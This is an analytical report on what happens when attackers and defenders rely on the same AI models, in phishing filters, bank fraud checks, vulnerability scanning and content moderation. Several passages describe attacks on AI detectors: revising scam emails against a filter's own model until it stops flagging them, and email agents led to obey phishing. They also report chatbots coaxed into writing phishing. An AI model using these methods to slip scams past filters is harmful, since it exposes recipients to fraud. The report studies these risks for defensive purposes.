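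Training models on one teacher's answers could reduce the number of inputs needed to defeat most of them by making the models more alike, but it could also do so by making each model easier to defeat. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have some evidence that weaker individual models do not fully explain the drop. In a group of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' average resistance to individual attacks fell by only 5.3%. They also used labels from one teacher to train 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits. Attackers then needed far fewer inputs to defeat most of the group, although each program was about as hard to defeat as before.

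These tests used open models, and the attacker had full access to their inner workings. An attacker who can only send requests to a hosted model has much less information, so the figures do not show how easily one input would defeat Claude, GPT and Gemini together. The figures may also be too high for the models tested, because the researchers' search could have missed inputs that defeat more models at once. The measure counts only the inputs an attacker ends up with and leaves out the work of finding them.

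The results still matter for hosted models because developers often train on one another's output. For example, Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of training on Claude's answers. If that is true, the laboratories' models may have become more alike in their weaknesses as well as their abilities, and a company that bought two of them for variety would get less variety than it expected.

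### Does it help to use several models?

Security companies have begun to recommend using several models to find software flaws. Palo Alto Networks says that no single model found more than 40% of the flaws in the company's own tests and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in this claim. Its Unit 42 division offers a service that assigns each task to whichever of several models handles it best, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

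The claim would matter a lot if it held generally. Three models that each found 40% of the flaws would together find 78% if they found them independently, but only 40% if they all found the same ones.

Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that another security company, Echo, had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three open-source projects. After removing repeats and false alarms, Echo counted 121 potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

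Three unrelated and incomplete searches would produce nearly the same numbers, so these results don't show that the models have very different blind spots. Suppose the code contained 300 such issues and each model found a random 48 of them. On average, 102 issues would appear in one model's results, 19 in two and one in all three. In that case, each model found about a sixth of the issues, and the three together missed nearly 180. If the models tend to find the same issues, they missed even more.

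A defender using a different model from the attacker's would have found only about eight of the attacker's 48 issues. A defender using both of the other models would have found about 14. A defender using the attacker's own model would probably have found more of them, since *HoF-Bench* suggests that repeated scans by one model overlap more than scans by different models.

Some support comes from researchers who aren't selling a product. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 models by the University of the Aegean and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. No model was reliably better than the rest across different types of code, so a company can't just pick the best one and ignore the others.

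The small overlap in flaws is consistent with the strong correlations that Kim and colleagues found, because the tasks are different. On a multiple-choice test, every model answers the same questions. In a search through a large program, a model can miss a flaw because it never examined that code closely, and another model may happen to look there. A message filter is more like the test, because it has to judge every message it receives. Using several models is therefore likely to help more with finding flaws than with filtering messages.

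Using more models also creates more work. Someone had to sort through all 446 findings that Echo's three models initially produced, and nearly three quarters were repeats, false alarms or otherwise useless.

A second model can also take over requests that the first one refuses, even if the two have the same blind spots, as long as their safeguards differ. TechTarget reports that the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 security vendors founded in July, has proposed a design that makes switching models easy by keeping a company's security data separate from the model that analyses it.

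Organisations that share one model can still make their systems differ. Microsoft did something like this in 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code so that an attack that worked on one computer might fail on the next. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication". Companies with the same scam filter could give the model different instructions, set different thresholds and add checks that involve no language model, such as how recently someone registered the web address in a message. An attacker who had found a successful message in private could then be less sure that it would work against a particular company. It is unclear how much security this would add, because the underlying model would still have the same weaknesses.

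## Scam messages written and detected by the same models

Researchers have had models write phishing emails, which trick people into opening a link or giving away information, and then tested how well models detect them. Most experiments measure either how persuasive the emails are or how accurate the detector is. Few compare detectors that use the same model that wrote the emails with detectors that use a different one, but some published results make that comparison possible.

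### The 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested one model at both writing and detecting scam messages. They recruited 101 people around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
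|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

Claude wrote a separate email to each person, using details an AI tool had found online, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group, so the result does not show that Claude was better at the experts' task. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates could also differ by 20 points or more. Claude's clearer advantage was cost. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated process cost about four cents. A scammer would make this saving whichever model the victim's filter used.

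The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o how suspicious 381 emails looked. Claude caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

Claude missed ten phishing emails, and the published rates imply that all ten were everyday phishing from online databases. It therefore caught all 101 test emails it had written itself, including the 51 that the researchers had sent to volunteers. More than half of the volunteers had clicked, and Claude could have warned them if it had been checking their mail.

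### The Reuters test with older volunteers

Both of those models are long out of date. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters to test newer chatbots in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). They sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The click rate per email was only 4.5%.

Reporters chose the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, according to the Reuters article, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. This probably raised the click rate, although the volunteers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study of emails. For comparison, the security company Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the test phishing emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 succeeded. The Reuters test included no emails by human writers, so it cannot show whether AI made the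 messages more effective.

Reporters got phishing emails from all six chatbots they tried. In Heiding and Lermen's own tests, though, Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Such requests are dual-use because a good phishing email can differ from an honest one only in the sender's intentions, as Heiding and colleagues pointed out earlier.

### Do models overlook their own scams?

If models favour their own writing, a filter might be too trusting of scams that the same model wrote. The 2024 results give no sign of this, but they are a weak test. Claude caught all of its own emails, all 200 by other models and all nine by human experts, so the detection rates could not show whether it treated its own differently.

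*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested 15 models on recognising AI-written text in general. None did best on its own text, but four did significantly better on their own text than on text by other models of the same generation. Recognising AI-written text is of limited use against scams, because honest companies also write emails with AI.

Detectors perform differently depending on who or what wrote the message. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, scored ten detectors on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nine did worse on AI-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, which scored highest on human-written messages, fell from 0.78 on those to 0.53 on AI-written ones. The two sets of messages came from different collections, so AI may not account for the whole drop. In a stricter comparison that changed only the model writing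 the messages, every detector's results changed.

The detector SecureNet caught just 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. But both scored only about 0.20 on DeepSeek's messages, so XGBoost must also have flagged many legitimate ones. A company that has tested its filter on one model's phishing therefore knows little about how well the filter will work on another's.

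A model that can recognise a scam can still write one. *GuardPhish* (2026) found that several open-weight models that were good at spotting phishing requests still produced usable phishing content when asked.

### Revising a message until it passes

A scammer can exploit a shared model even if the model is not biased towards its own writing. A scammer with access to the model behind a filter can ask it whether a message looks suspicious, then change the message and ask again until the model no longer flags it. Heiding and Lermen warn that attackers can do this because they have the same models that detectors use.

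In the 2024 experiment, researchers had to do something similar by hand. Email programs kept blocking the ordinary spam chosen for the control group, so the researchers rewrote it until every program they tried let it through.

*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) found that one simple AI rewrite made phishing emails harder for every detector it tested to catch, although detectors based on language models held up better than older kinds.

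Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, measured how much repeated revision can help phishing emails get past AI agents that manage an inbox. They counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. Six agents detected every phishing email in a sample from old public collections. Tan and colleagues then had one model revise the instructions for writing phishing emails, and kept each change that made an agent fail more often.

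Thirteen rounds of revising scam emails against Qwen3.7-Plus reduced its detection rate from 91.7% to zero. The share of cases in which it did what the email asked or drafted an unsafe reply rose from 8.3% to 83.3%. An agent that reads and answers mail is thus both the detector and the potential victim. The test used fake secrets and sent nothing, so it did not measure actual losses.

The researchers also tried each set of emails on the other agents. This comes close to comparing a world where the scammer and the filter share a model with one where they do not. Revision clearly worked against four of the six models:

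| Model screening the emails | Detected when revised against the same model | Detected when revised against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 36% |
| Grok-4.20 | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 75% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 31% |
| Average | 20% | 49% |

On average, 80% of the emails got past a model when the writer had practised on that model, and 51% still did when the writer had practised on a different one. The gap is uncertain because each set had only about 12 phishing emails. It may also be overstated, because Tan and colleagues selected the instructions that had done best on similarly small batches.

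Revising the phishing emails did not help them evade Claude Sonnet 5, which detected every email in all six sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them all, so this is further evidence against the idea that models overlook scams written by models in their own family. Two other Claude models detected at least 91% of each set. High detection rates were not unique to Claude models, since GPT-5.6 also detected every email.

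Some of the models with these high rates also mishandled legitimate messages. In one set, Claude Opus 4.8 detected 11 of 12 phishing emails but archived, ignored or otherwise set aside six of the eight legitimate ones. Results also varied widely between models from the same company. GPT-5 mini detected only 9% of a set that GPT-5.6 detected in full. This matters because anyone screening millions of messages has a strong reason to choose a small, cheap model.

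Defenders can use the same method. *MultiPhishGuard* (2025) describes a detector trained against a model that keeps revising phishing emails to get past it.

The provider of a hosted model might notice a customer who submits fifty versions of the same suspicious message. But a company testing its own filter would do this too, so the pattern alone does not identify a scammer. With an open-weight model, the provider would not see the attempts.

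### From detection rates to protection

A filter's effect on victims also depends on how many legitimate messages it blocks and how many people it covers. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) gives realistic error rates for text messages. It collected 175,430 scam texts that people had posted on Reddit and asked four models a simple question about each, as an ordinary user might.

GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Its provider's content filter also blocked it from judging 6,149 of them, or 3.5%, for reasons such as profanity, so a safeguard interfered with a defensive task. Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless messages. A model trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of harmless messages. Spam filters in actual use usually keep both kinds of error below 1%.

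The harmless messages were casual conversations. Genuine bank alerts and delivery notices look more like scams, so Llama's false alarm rate would probably be higher in practice.

Suppose a filter with Llama's error rates screens a million messages, of which one in 1,000 is a scam. Scammers might send their messages unrevised, or revise them until the filter catches only 20%, the average in Tan and colleagues' test. The filter might also protect only 60% of recipients.

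| | Scams caught | Scams delivered | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised scams, everyone protected | 931 | 69 | 4,995 |
| Unrevised scams, 60% protected | 559 | 441 | 2,997 |
| Revised scams, everyone protected | 200 | 800 | 4,995 |
| Revised scams, 60% protected | 120 | 880 | 2,997 |

Because scams are so rare, even in the best case the filter blocks more than five legitimate messages for each scam it catches. When scammers revise their messages, that number rises to 25. If each blocked legitimate message costs its recipient 50 cents' worth of trouble, the filter is worth having when the average scam message would do more than about $2.70 of damage, or about $12.50 once scammers revise their messages. More false alarms are acceptable if the filter shows a warning instead of blocking the message, but people may learn to ignore the warnings.

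Reducing the filter's coverage from 100% to 60% lets through 372 more scams, as many as if its detection rate had fallen from 93% to 56%. Scammers can also seek out gaps in coverage. Many of the scam texts in the Reddit collection tried to move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, where encryption can keep a filter from reading it.

### Scams that unfold over many messages

Romance and investment scams can begin with days of friendly conversation, which makes any one message hard to judge. In the Reddit test, models most often misjudged "wrong number" texts, which seem meant for someone else and invite a reply.

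Providers have the same difficulty when scammers use their models to hold these conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) created 250 AI-written romance scam dialogues, each covering seven days, to test the content filters that Google, OpenAI and Meta offer developers. It notes that most of a romance scam is harmless-looking chat and that a human will probably make the final demand for money. The provider may therefore have no reason to refuse or investigate. Three people who had escaped or left forced labour in scam compounds told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions.

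A filter that judges every message separately also has more chances to raise a false alarm. The romance scams in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) ranged from 5 to 63 messages, with a median of 14. If a filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each honest message, it would flag 13% of honest conversations with 14 messages and 47% of those with 63. The filter could wait and judge the whole conversation, but by then the victim may have paid.

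A useful detector would have to notice that a conversation is becoming dangerous. *PreScam* (2026) tested whether models could do this, using 11,573 real scams of 20 kinds drawn from 177,989 user reports. The models had to predict whether a scam was close to its end and what the scammer would do next. They recognised some warning signs but had trouble following how the risk grew.

It is unclear whether sharing a model helps the scammer more or less in a long conversation than in a single message. The scammer cannot finalize the text in private, because the next message depends on the victim's reply, but can rehearse with a model playing the victim. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) uses this setup for research, with models acting out both sides of a scam in English and Chinese and people checking how each dialogue ended.

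### Three scam checks for every scam?

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) estimates that there are up to three scam checks for every criminal use of ChatGPT. A recap on OpenAI's forum of a talk by one of its investigators omits the "up to" and instead compares scam checks with scammers' attempts at misuse.

People send about 15 million scam-checking messages a month, which would mean scammers send at least five million messages, if both figures cover the same period and count uses in the same way.

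Even an exact ratio of defensive to fraudulent uses would not show which side gains more. Suppose that for every request from a scammer, three people each ask about a suspicious message, and one in 20 such people would otherwise have lost $2,000. The three checks prevent $300 of losses on average. If the scammer's request improves a message to 10,000 people and one more of them loses $2,000 as a result, the harm is nearly seven times the benefit. If the request only translates a reply to one victim and raises the chance of a $2,000 loss by one percentage point, the expected harm is $20 and the benefit is 15 times as large.

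Some requests also matter more than others within a single scam. CyberScoop reports that some accounts returned to ask ChatGPT about replies from their targets, a sign that the scheme was partly working. Help at that stage could matter far more than help drafting a first message that nobody answers.

The protective uses are just as uneven. People who check a message are already suspicious, and many would not have paid anyway, while those most at risk may never ask. A wrong answer can also do harm by reassuring someone who was right to be worried. OpenAI found that the model identified every operation for at least one person, but it could still have given many others wrong answers.

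A better measure would compare the later losses of people who asked about real scams with those of similar people who received the same messages but did not ask. It would also have to estimate how much less scammers would have stolen without ChatGPT, given that they could have used another model.

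## Banks, fraud detection and dependence on a few AI providers

If a scam message gets past a filter and fools someone, their bank may still be able to stop the payment. Whether a fraudster gains from using the same AI model as the bank depends on what the bank uses the model for.

### What fraud detection runs on

Banks mostly check payments with older statistical models that they or their suppliers have trained on past payments. Such a model calculates a risk score from the amount, the time, the customer's device and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. The bank lets low-scoring payments through and delays, questions or blocks the rest. The score has to arrive in a fraction of a second, and staff may have to explain it later, so a small specialised model suits the job better than a large language model.

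The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists fraud detection among banks' uses of "traditional AI", which it distinguishes from language models and agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms used AI but that foundation models made up only 17% of the uses. That share has probably grown since. A worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), gives newer figures for what financial firms use AI for:

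| Use of AI | Firms at pilot stage or beyond |
|---|---|
| Process automation | 79% |
| Software engineering | 75% |
| Customer support | 74% |
| Data and knowledge management | 69% |
| Fraud detection | 58% |
| Credit risk modelling | 54% |

These figures include trials and do not separate foundation models from older kinds of AI. But programming and customer support, where foundation models are especially useful, are both more common uses than fraud detection.

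Banks are starting to use foundation models for work around the risk score, such as reading documents, reviewing alerts, talking to customers and helping investigators. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, describes AI agents that already detect fraud during live calls to contact centres. CommBank's engineers are working with OpenAI's engineers to counter scams. Some payment companies have also built their own large models. In 2025 Stripe announced what it called a foundation model, trained on billions of transactions. Fraudsters cannot rent this model as they can rent Claude or GPT.

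All this greatly limits what a fraudster gains from sharing a model with a bank. A scammer can privately test and revise a message using the model behind a mail filter, but can only test a bank's scoring model by sending a real payment, which the bank records. Banks that buy the same scoring system may still miss the same kinds of fraud, but that would be true even without foundation models.

The remaining risk depends on whether the foundation model can overrule the scoring model. Suppose fraudsters attempt 1,000 payments, and the scoring model flags 800 and misses 200. If a foundation model reviews the alerts and wrongly clears 5% of them, 40 more fraudulent payments go through, for a total of 240. If fraudsters learn to write invoices and explanations that fool the reviewer half the time, the total rises to 600. A bank could instead use the foundation model only to look for fraud among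 the payments that the scoring model passed. If fraudsters fooled it every time, 200 payments would go through, the same number as without a foundation model.

### What the bank knows and the fraudster does not

A bank can give its models information that a fraudster with the same foundation model does not have, such as how each customer usually pays, which devices they use and, if banks pool their reports, which accounts have received stolen money elsewhere. Using the model to write more convincing scam messages does not change any of this information.

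Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A first payment to a new recipient is ten times as common among frauds as among honest payments, an unfamiliar device is 30 times as common, and a recipient whom another bank has reported is 100 times as common. If these signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds of fraud by its ratio. The first column below shows a case where a thief has taken over the account. The second shows a case where a scammer has persuaded the customer to pay, so the device is familiar and provides almost no evidence either way.

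| What the bank knows | Chance of fraud if a thief is paying | Chance of fraud if the customer is paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The recipient is new | 1% | 1% |
| The device is unfamiliar | 23% | |
| Another bank has reported the recipient | 97% | 50% |

The bank's private data is therefore most useful against account theft. When a fraudster tricks customers into making the payment themselves, much of that data looks normal, and reports from other banks matter far more. Fraudsters can avoid those reports for a while by using new accounts. They can also tell the victim what to say if the bank calls, and a language model could help them write the script.

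A bank that wants a hosted model to use its private data has to send that data to the provider. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks and other companies fear that the data they share could help train future competitors. A bank can forbid training on its data by contract, or run an open-weight model itself. Small banks have less data, so they gain more from pooled reports than large banks.

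### Fake voices, faces and documents

Generative AI most weakens the bank checks that depend on whether a person or document seems genuine. Suppose a telephone voice check accepts 99% of real customers and 1% of impostors. Passing it multiplies the odds that the caller is the customer by 99. If impostors use cloned voices and the check accepts half of them, passing it only about doubles those odds.

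In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his own voice, along with his date of birth, to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, many of them identity documents. Criminals had used some of these documents to open accounts and launder money from other frauds through them.

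The best-known deepfake fraud began in January 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the officer and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

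Calling the chief financial officer on a known number before paying would probably have exposed the fraud. The banks could see 15 transfers to five accounts, however convincing the deepfake was, but large payments to several suppliers may be routine for a big engineering firm. There is no public evidence that the fraudsters used the same model as Arup or its bank, so the case illustrates how AI in general helps fraudsters.

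Using the same AI provider as a fraudster could help a bank detect fake images. Google puts an invisible mark called SynthID in images that its models generate, so a bank with access to Google's detector could recognise some fakes. This does not help if the fraudster uses an open-weight image model that adds no such mark.

### What supervisors say about reliance on a few providers

Supervisors were already worried about banks' dependence on a few technology companies before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) 2024 report on AI identified reliance on outside suppliers, and how few of them there are, as key vulnerabilities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). The FSB's October 2025 report included a case study of the AI supply chain. Financial Stability Board (2025) summarises the issues as criticality,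 concentration and substitutability, which roughly mean how much a bank needs a provider, how many other banks use it and how easily they could replace it.

The FSB's 2025 report listed dependence on suppliers among the vulnerabilities that are "particularly difficult to monitor" because data is scarce, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). In the 2024 UK survey, a third of firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. Financial Institutions News' *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services* adds that the top three companies accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. By this measure, firms relied more heavily on a few companies for cloud computing than for models. A bank that reaches two different models through one cloud loses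 both if the cloud fails.

In April 2025, a Bank of England paper on AI in the financial system warned that firms might come to rely on a few AI providers and that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, says more about attacks. It expects the balance between attackers and defenders to depend on how much the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how quickly firms learn to repair flaws. It then considers three scenarios:

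- Defenders stay ahead, but their dependence on a handful of AI providers may become "a new channel of concentration risk".
- Large firms defend themselves well, but a failure at a shared supplier disrupts several of them at once.
- Attackers get better models quickly, firms adapt too slowly, and the number of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply.

Dependence on AI providers thus appears as a cost of the best outcome, because firms stay ahead of attackers by using those providers' models.

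The UK has been slow to use its powers over such suppliers. Once a supplier is designated a critical third party, financial regulators can investigate it and enforce rules against it. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year (Linklaters, *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*). The regime had existed for more than a year, but the government had not designated anyone (SCL, *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*). The committee also accused the authorities of waiting to see what would happen, a criticism that the Bank of England's deputy governor rejected (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

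In July, the UK Treasury designated its first four critical third parties. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* lists them as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus Oracle. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* reports that the Treasury had found two thirds of British firms relied on these four. The EU had designated 19 technology companies in November 2025, also including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry*, 2025). The UK list does not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Supervising cloud providers covers part of the risk, since many banks use hosted models through them, but it gives regulators little control over what a model refuses or when its provider withdraws it.

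The FSB's *Sound Practices* advises financial firms to manage concentration and plan for continuity when they buy AI. It offers 12 non-binding practices for firms to choose from. The FSB released the final version in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

### Outages, common errors and attacks on many banks

Reliance on one provider can harm many banks if the provider's service stops, its model makes the same mistake everywhere, or an attack that works at one bank works at the others. The evidence is strongest for outages. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted online services at many companies, including Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland.

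An AI provider's service can also stop for political reasons. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US export-control directive of 12 June 2026. The government cited a risk that users could get past the safeguards, but Anthropic considered that risk minimal (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). The commerce secretary first let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of "trusted partners", and the government later lifted the controls entirely. Around 1 July, Anthropic was restoring Fable 5 with more safeguards (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*). Any bank that depended on Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks and then got back a more restricted service. There are no reports that fraud detection failed at any bank, which is consistent with the core detectors using other models.

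Access can also differ between a bank's own offices. JPMorganChase blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude in June, after Goldman Sachs made a similar move in April (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). A global bank therefore cannot assume that all its staff will be able to use the same hosted model.

Banks that share a provider have outages at the same time, though not more often. If ten banks each use a different provider, and each provider fails for three days a year, the banks have 30 days of outages in total. The total is the same if all ten use one such provider, but the outages then fall on the same three days, and a customer cannot get round the problem by using an account at another bank.

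Tests have shown that different language models often make the same mistakes, but not that this has caused losses at several banks, so the danger is mostly a forecast. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is testing whether AI trading systems might sell at the same time in a crisis and deepen a market fall. In fraud detection, banks have some protection if they train scoring models on their own customers' payments, because their models learn from different data.

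An attack that defeats the same AI model at many banks is also a forecast, and the Bank of England describes attacks on many firms at once in scenarios, not past cases. The same problem is well documented in ordinary software. In 2023 one criminal group used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. A shared AI model could create a similar opening if banks let it approve payments or change customers' details. If it only drafts summaries for staff, an attacker who fools it still has to get past the staff and the scoring model. The calculation for shared filters suggests that the provider would also have to repair such a weakness within hours to make up for exposing every bank at once.

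### Which banks got Claude Mythos Preview

Banks also need AI to find flaws in their own software, and in April 2026 few could get the best model for this, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners Anthropic named when it announced the model. That week the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about it. RTÉ reports that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Later in April, Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that several US banks had access and that European and British banks were to follow.

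Banks with access to Mythos repaired some flaws in days that they might previously have left for weeks, according to ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. Its sources expected banks to take systems offline more often as a result. Faster repair is risky because a rushed change can break something. If a bank makes 200 changes a month and 1% cause a fault, it has two faults. At 1,000 changes a month it has ten, and it would have to cut the failure rate to 0.2% to stay at two. The Bank of England expects more errors of this kind in all three of its scenarios.

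In May the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest US banks, which gave them more time to repair their systems (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*). The pause was reasonable for a short time, since the same specialists often have to answer examiners and repair systems, but it also reduced outside checking while the risk was rising.

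Smaller banks faced higher barriers, including the price and a lack of processing power, according to ARY News' sources. The lack of processing power is harder to understand as an obstacle, since a bank doesn't need powerful computers to use a hosted model. The large banks shared some of their findings, which helps others that use the same software but doesn't reveal flaws in their own code.

The strongest complaints came from Germany. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, the German central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*). Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, wanted the European Commission and European governments to press Anthropic or the Trump administration for access. The Bundesbank warned that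 without access, European banks would be defenceless against a new kind of attack (it-daily, *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*). The Commission had already met Anthropic for a technical briefing, according to Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow*.

Calling European banks "defenceless" was too strong while attackers did not have Mythos either. The banks also benefited when American companies repaired software that both used. But nobody outside a bank could search its private code on its behalf, and many banks run old systems that few other organisations use. European banks were therefore likely to have repaired fewer of the flaws in their own systems by the time attackers had comparable models. The June shutdown supports Theurer's view that access was a political question, since the American directive had been aimed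 at foreign nationals.

The Federal Reserve, like the European banks, lacked access to Mythos. It was still trying to get the model on 15 July, three months after it had helped warn the banks about it. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," its chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Warsh also wanted access to other new models for the Fed and other institutions.

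British authorities became more cautious between April and July. On 22 April an industry group convened by the Bank of England said the sector was "prepared" (Bloomberg, 2026, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*). In May the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA said in a joint statement that leading models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner (Insurance Journal, 2026, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*). By July the Bank was asking whether firms' ability to recover from an attack was still good enough.

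In a letter to the Treasury Committee's chair, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called some restriction on access an important part of managing the risk, but wanted more international cooperation (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). He also noted that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind and that many firms were already defending themselves with the latest models available to them. This weakens the case that access to Mythos is decisive, because a bank without it could still search its code with another model, although that model's safeguards might block part of the work.

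The European Central Bank focused on what banks would do with or without Mythos. According to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), on 7 July it asked the largest euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, attackers could expect an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview around that deadline.

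## Content moderation when posts and filters use the same models

A social media platform often has to judge a post mainly by its words, which the abuser has chosen, whereas a bank can check a payment against data that a fraudster never sees. If the platform uses a language model to judge the post, the abuser may have used the same model to write it.

### How platforms judge posts in 2026

In August 2023, OpenAI proposed that platforms use GPT-4 for moderation. Experts would write a rule, use it to label some posts, compare their labels with GPT-4's, and clarify the rule where the labels differed. Three years later, language models do much of the moderation at Facebook and Instagram.

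Meta announced in March 2026 that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems and rely less on the outside companies that supply human reviewers. The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that AI will take over a task only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. People still write the rules, check the systems and make the final decision on appeals against losing an account. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta wants them to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

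In Meta's early tests, one system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But in November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often get nuance wrong, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also includes Meta's reply that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations.

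Both accounts could be true. An average can improve while results in some languages get worse. The number of wrongful removals can also rise while the error rate falls. If the 13% is a drop in mistakes per post checked, a system that checks 20% more posts than people did would make about 4% more mistakes in total.

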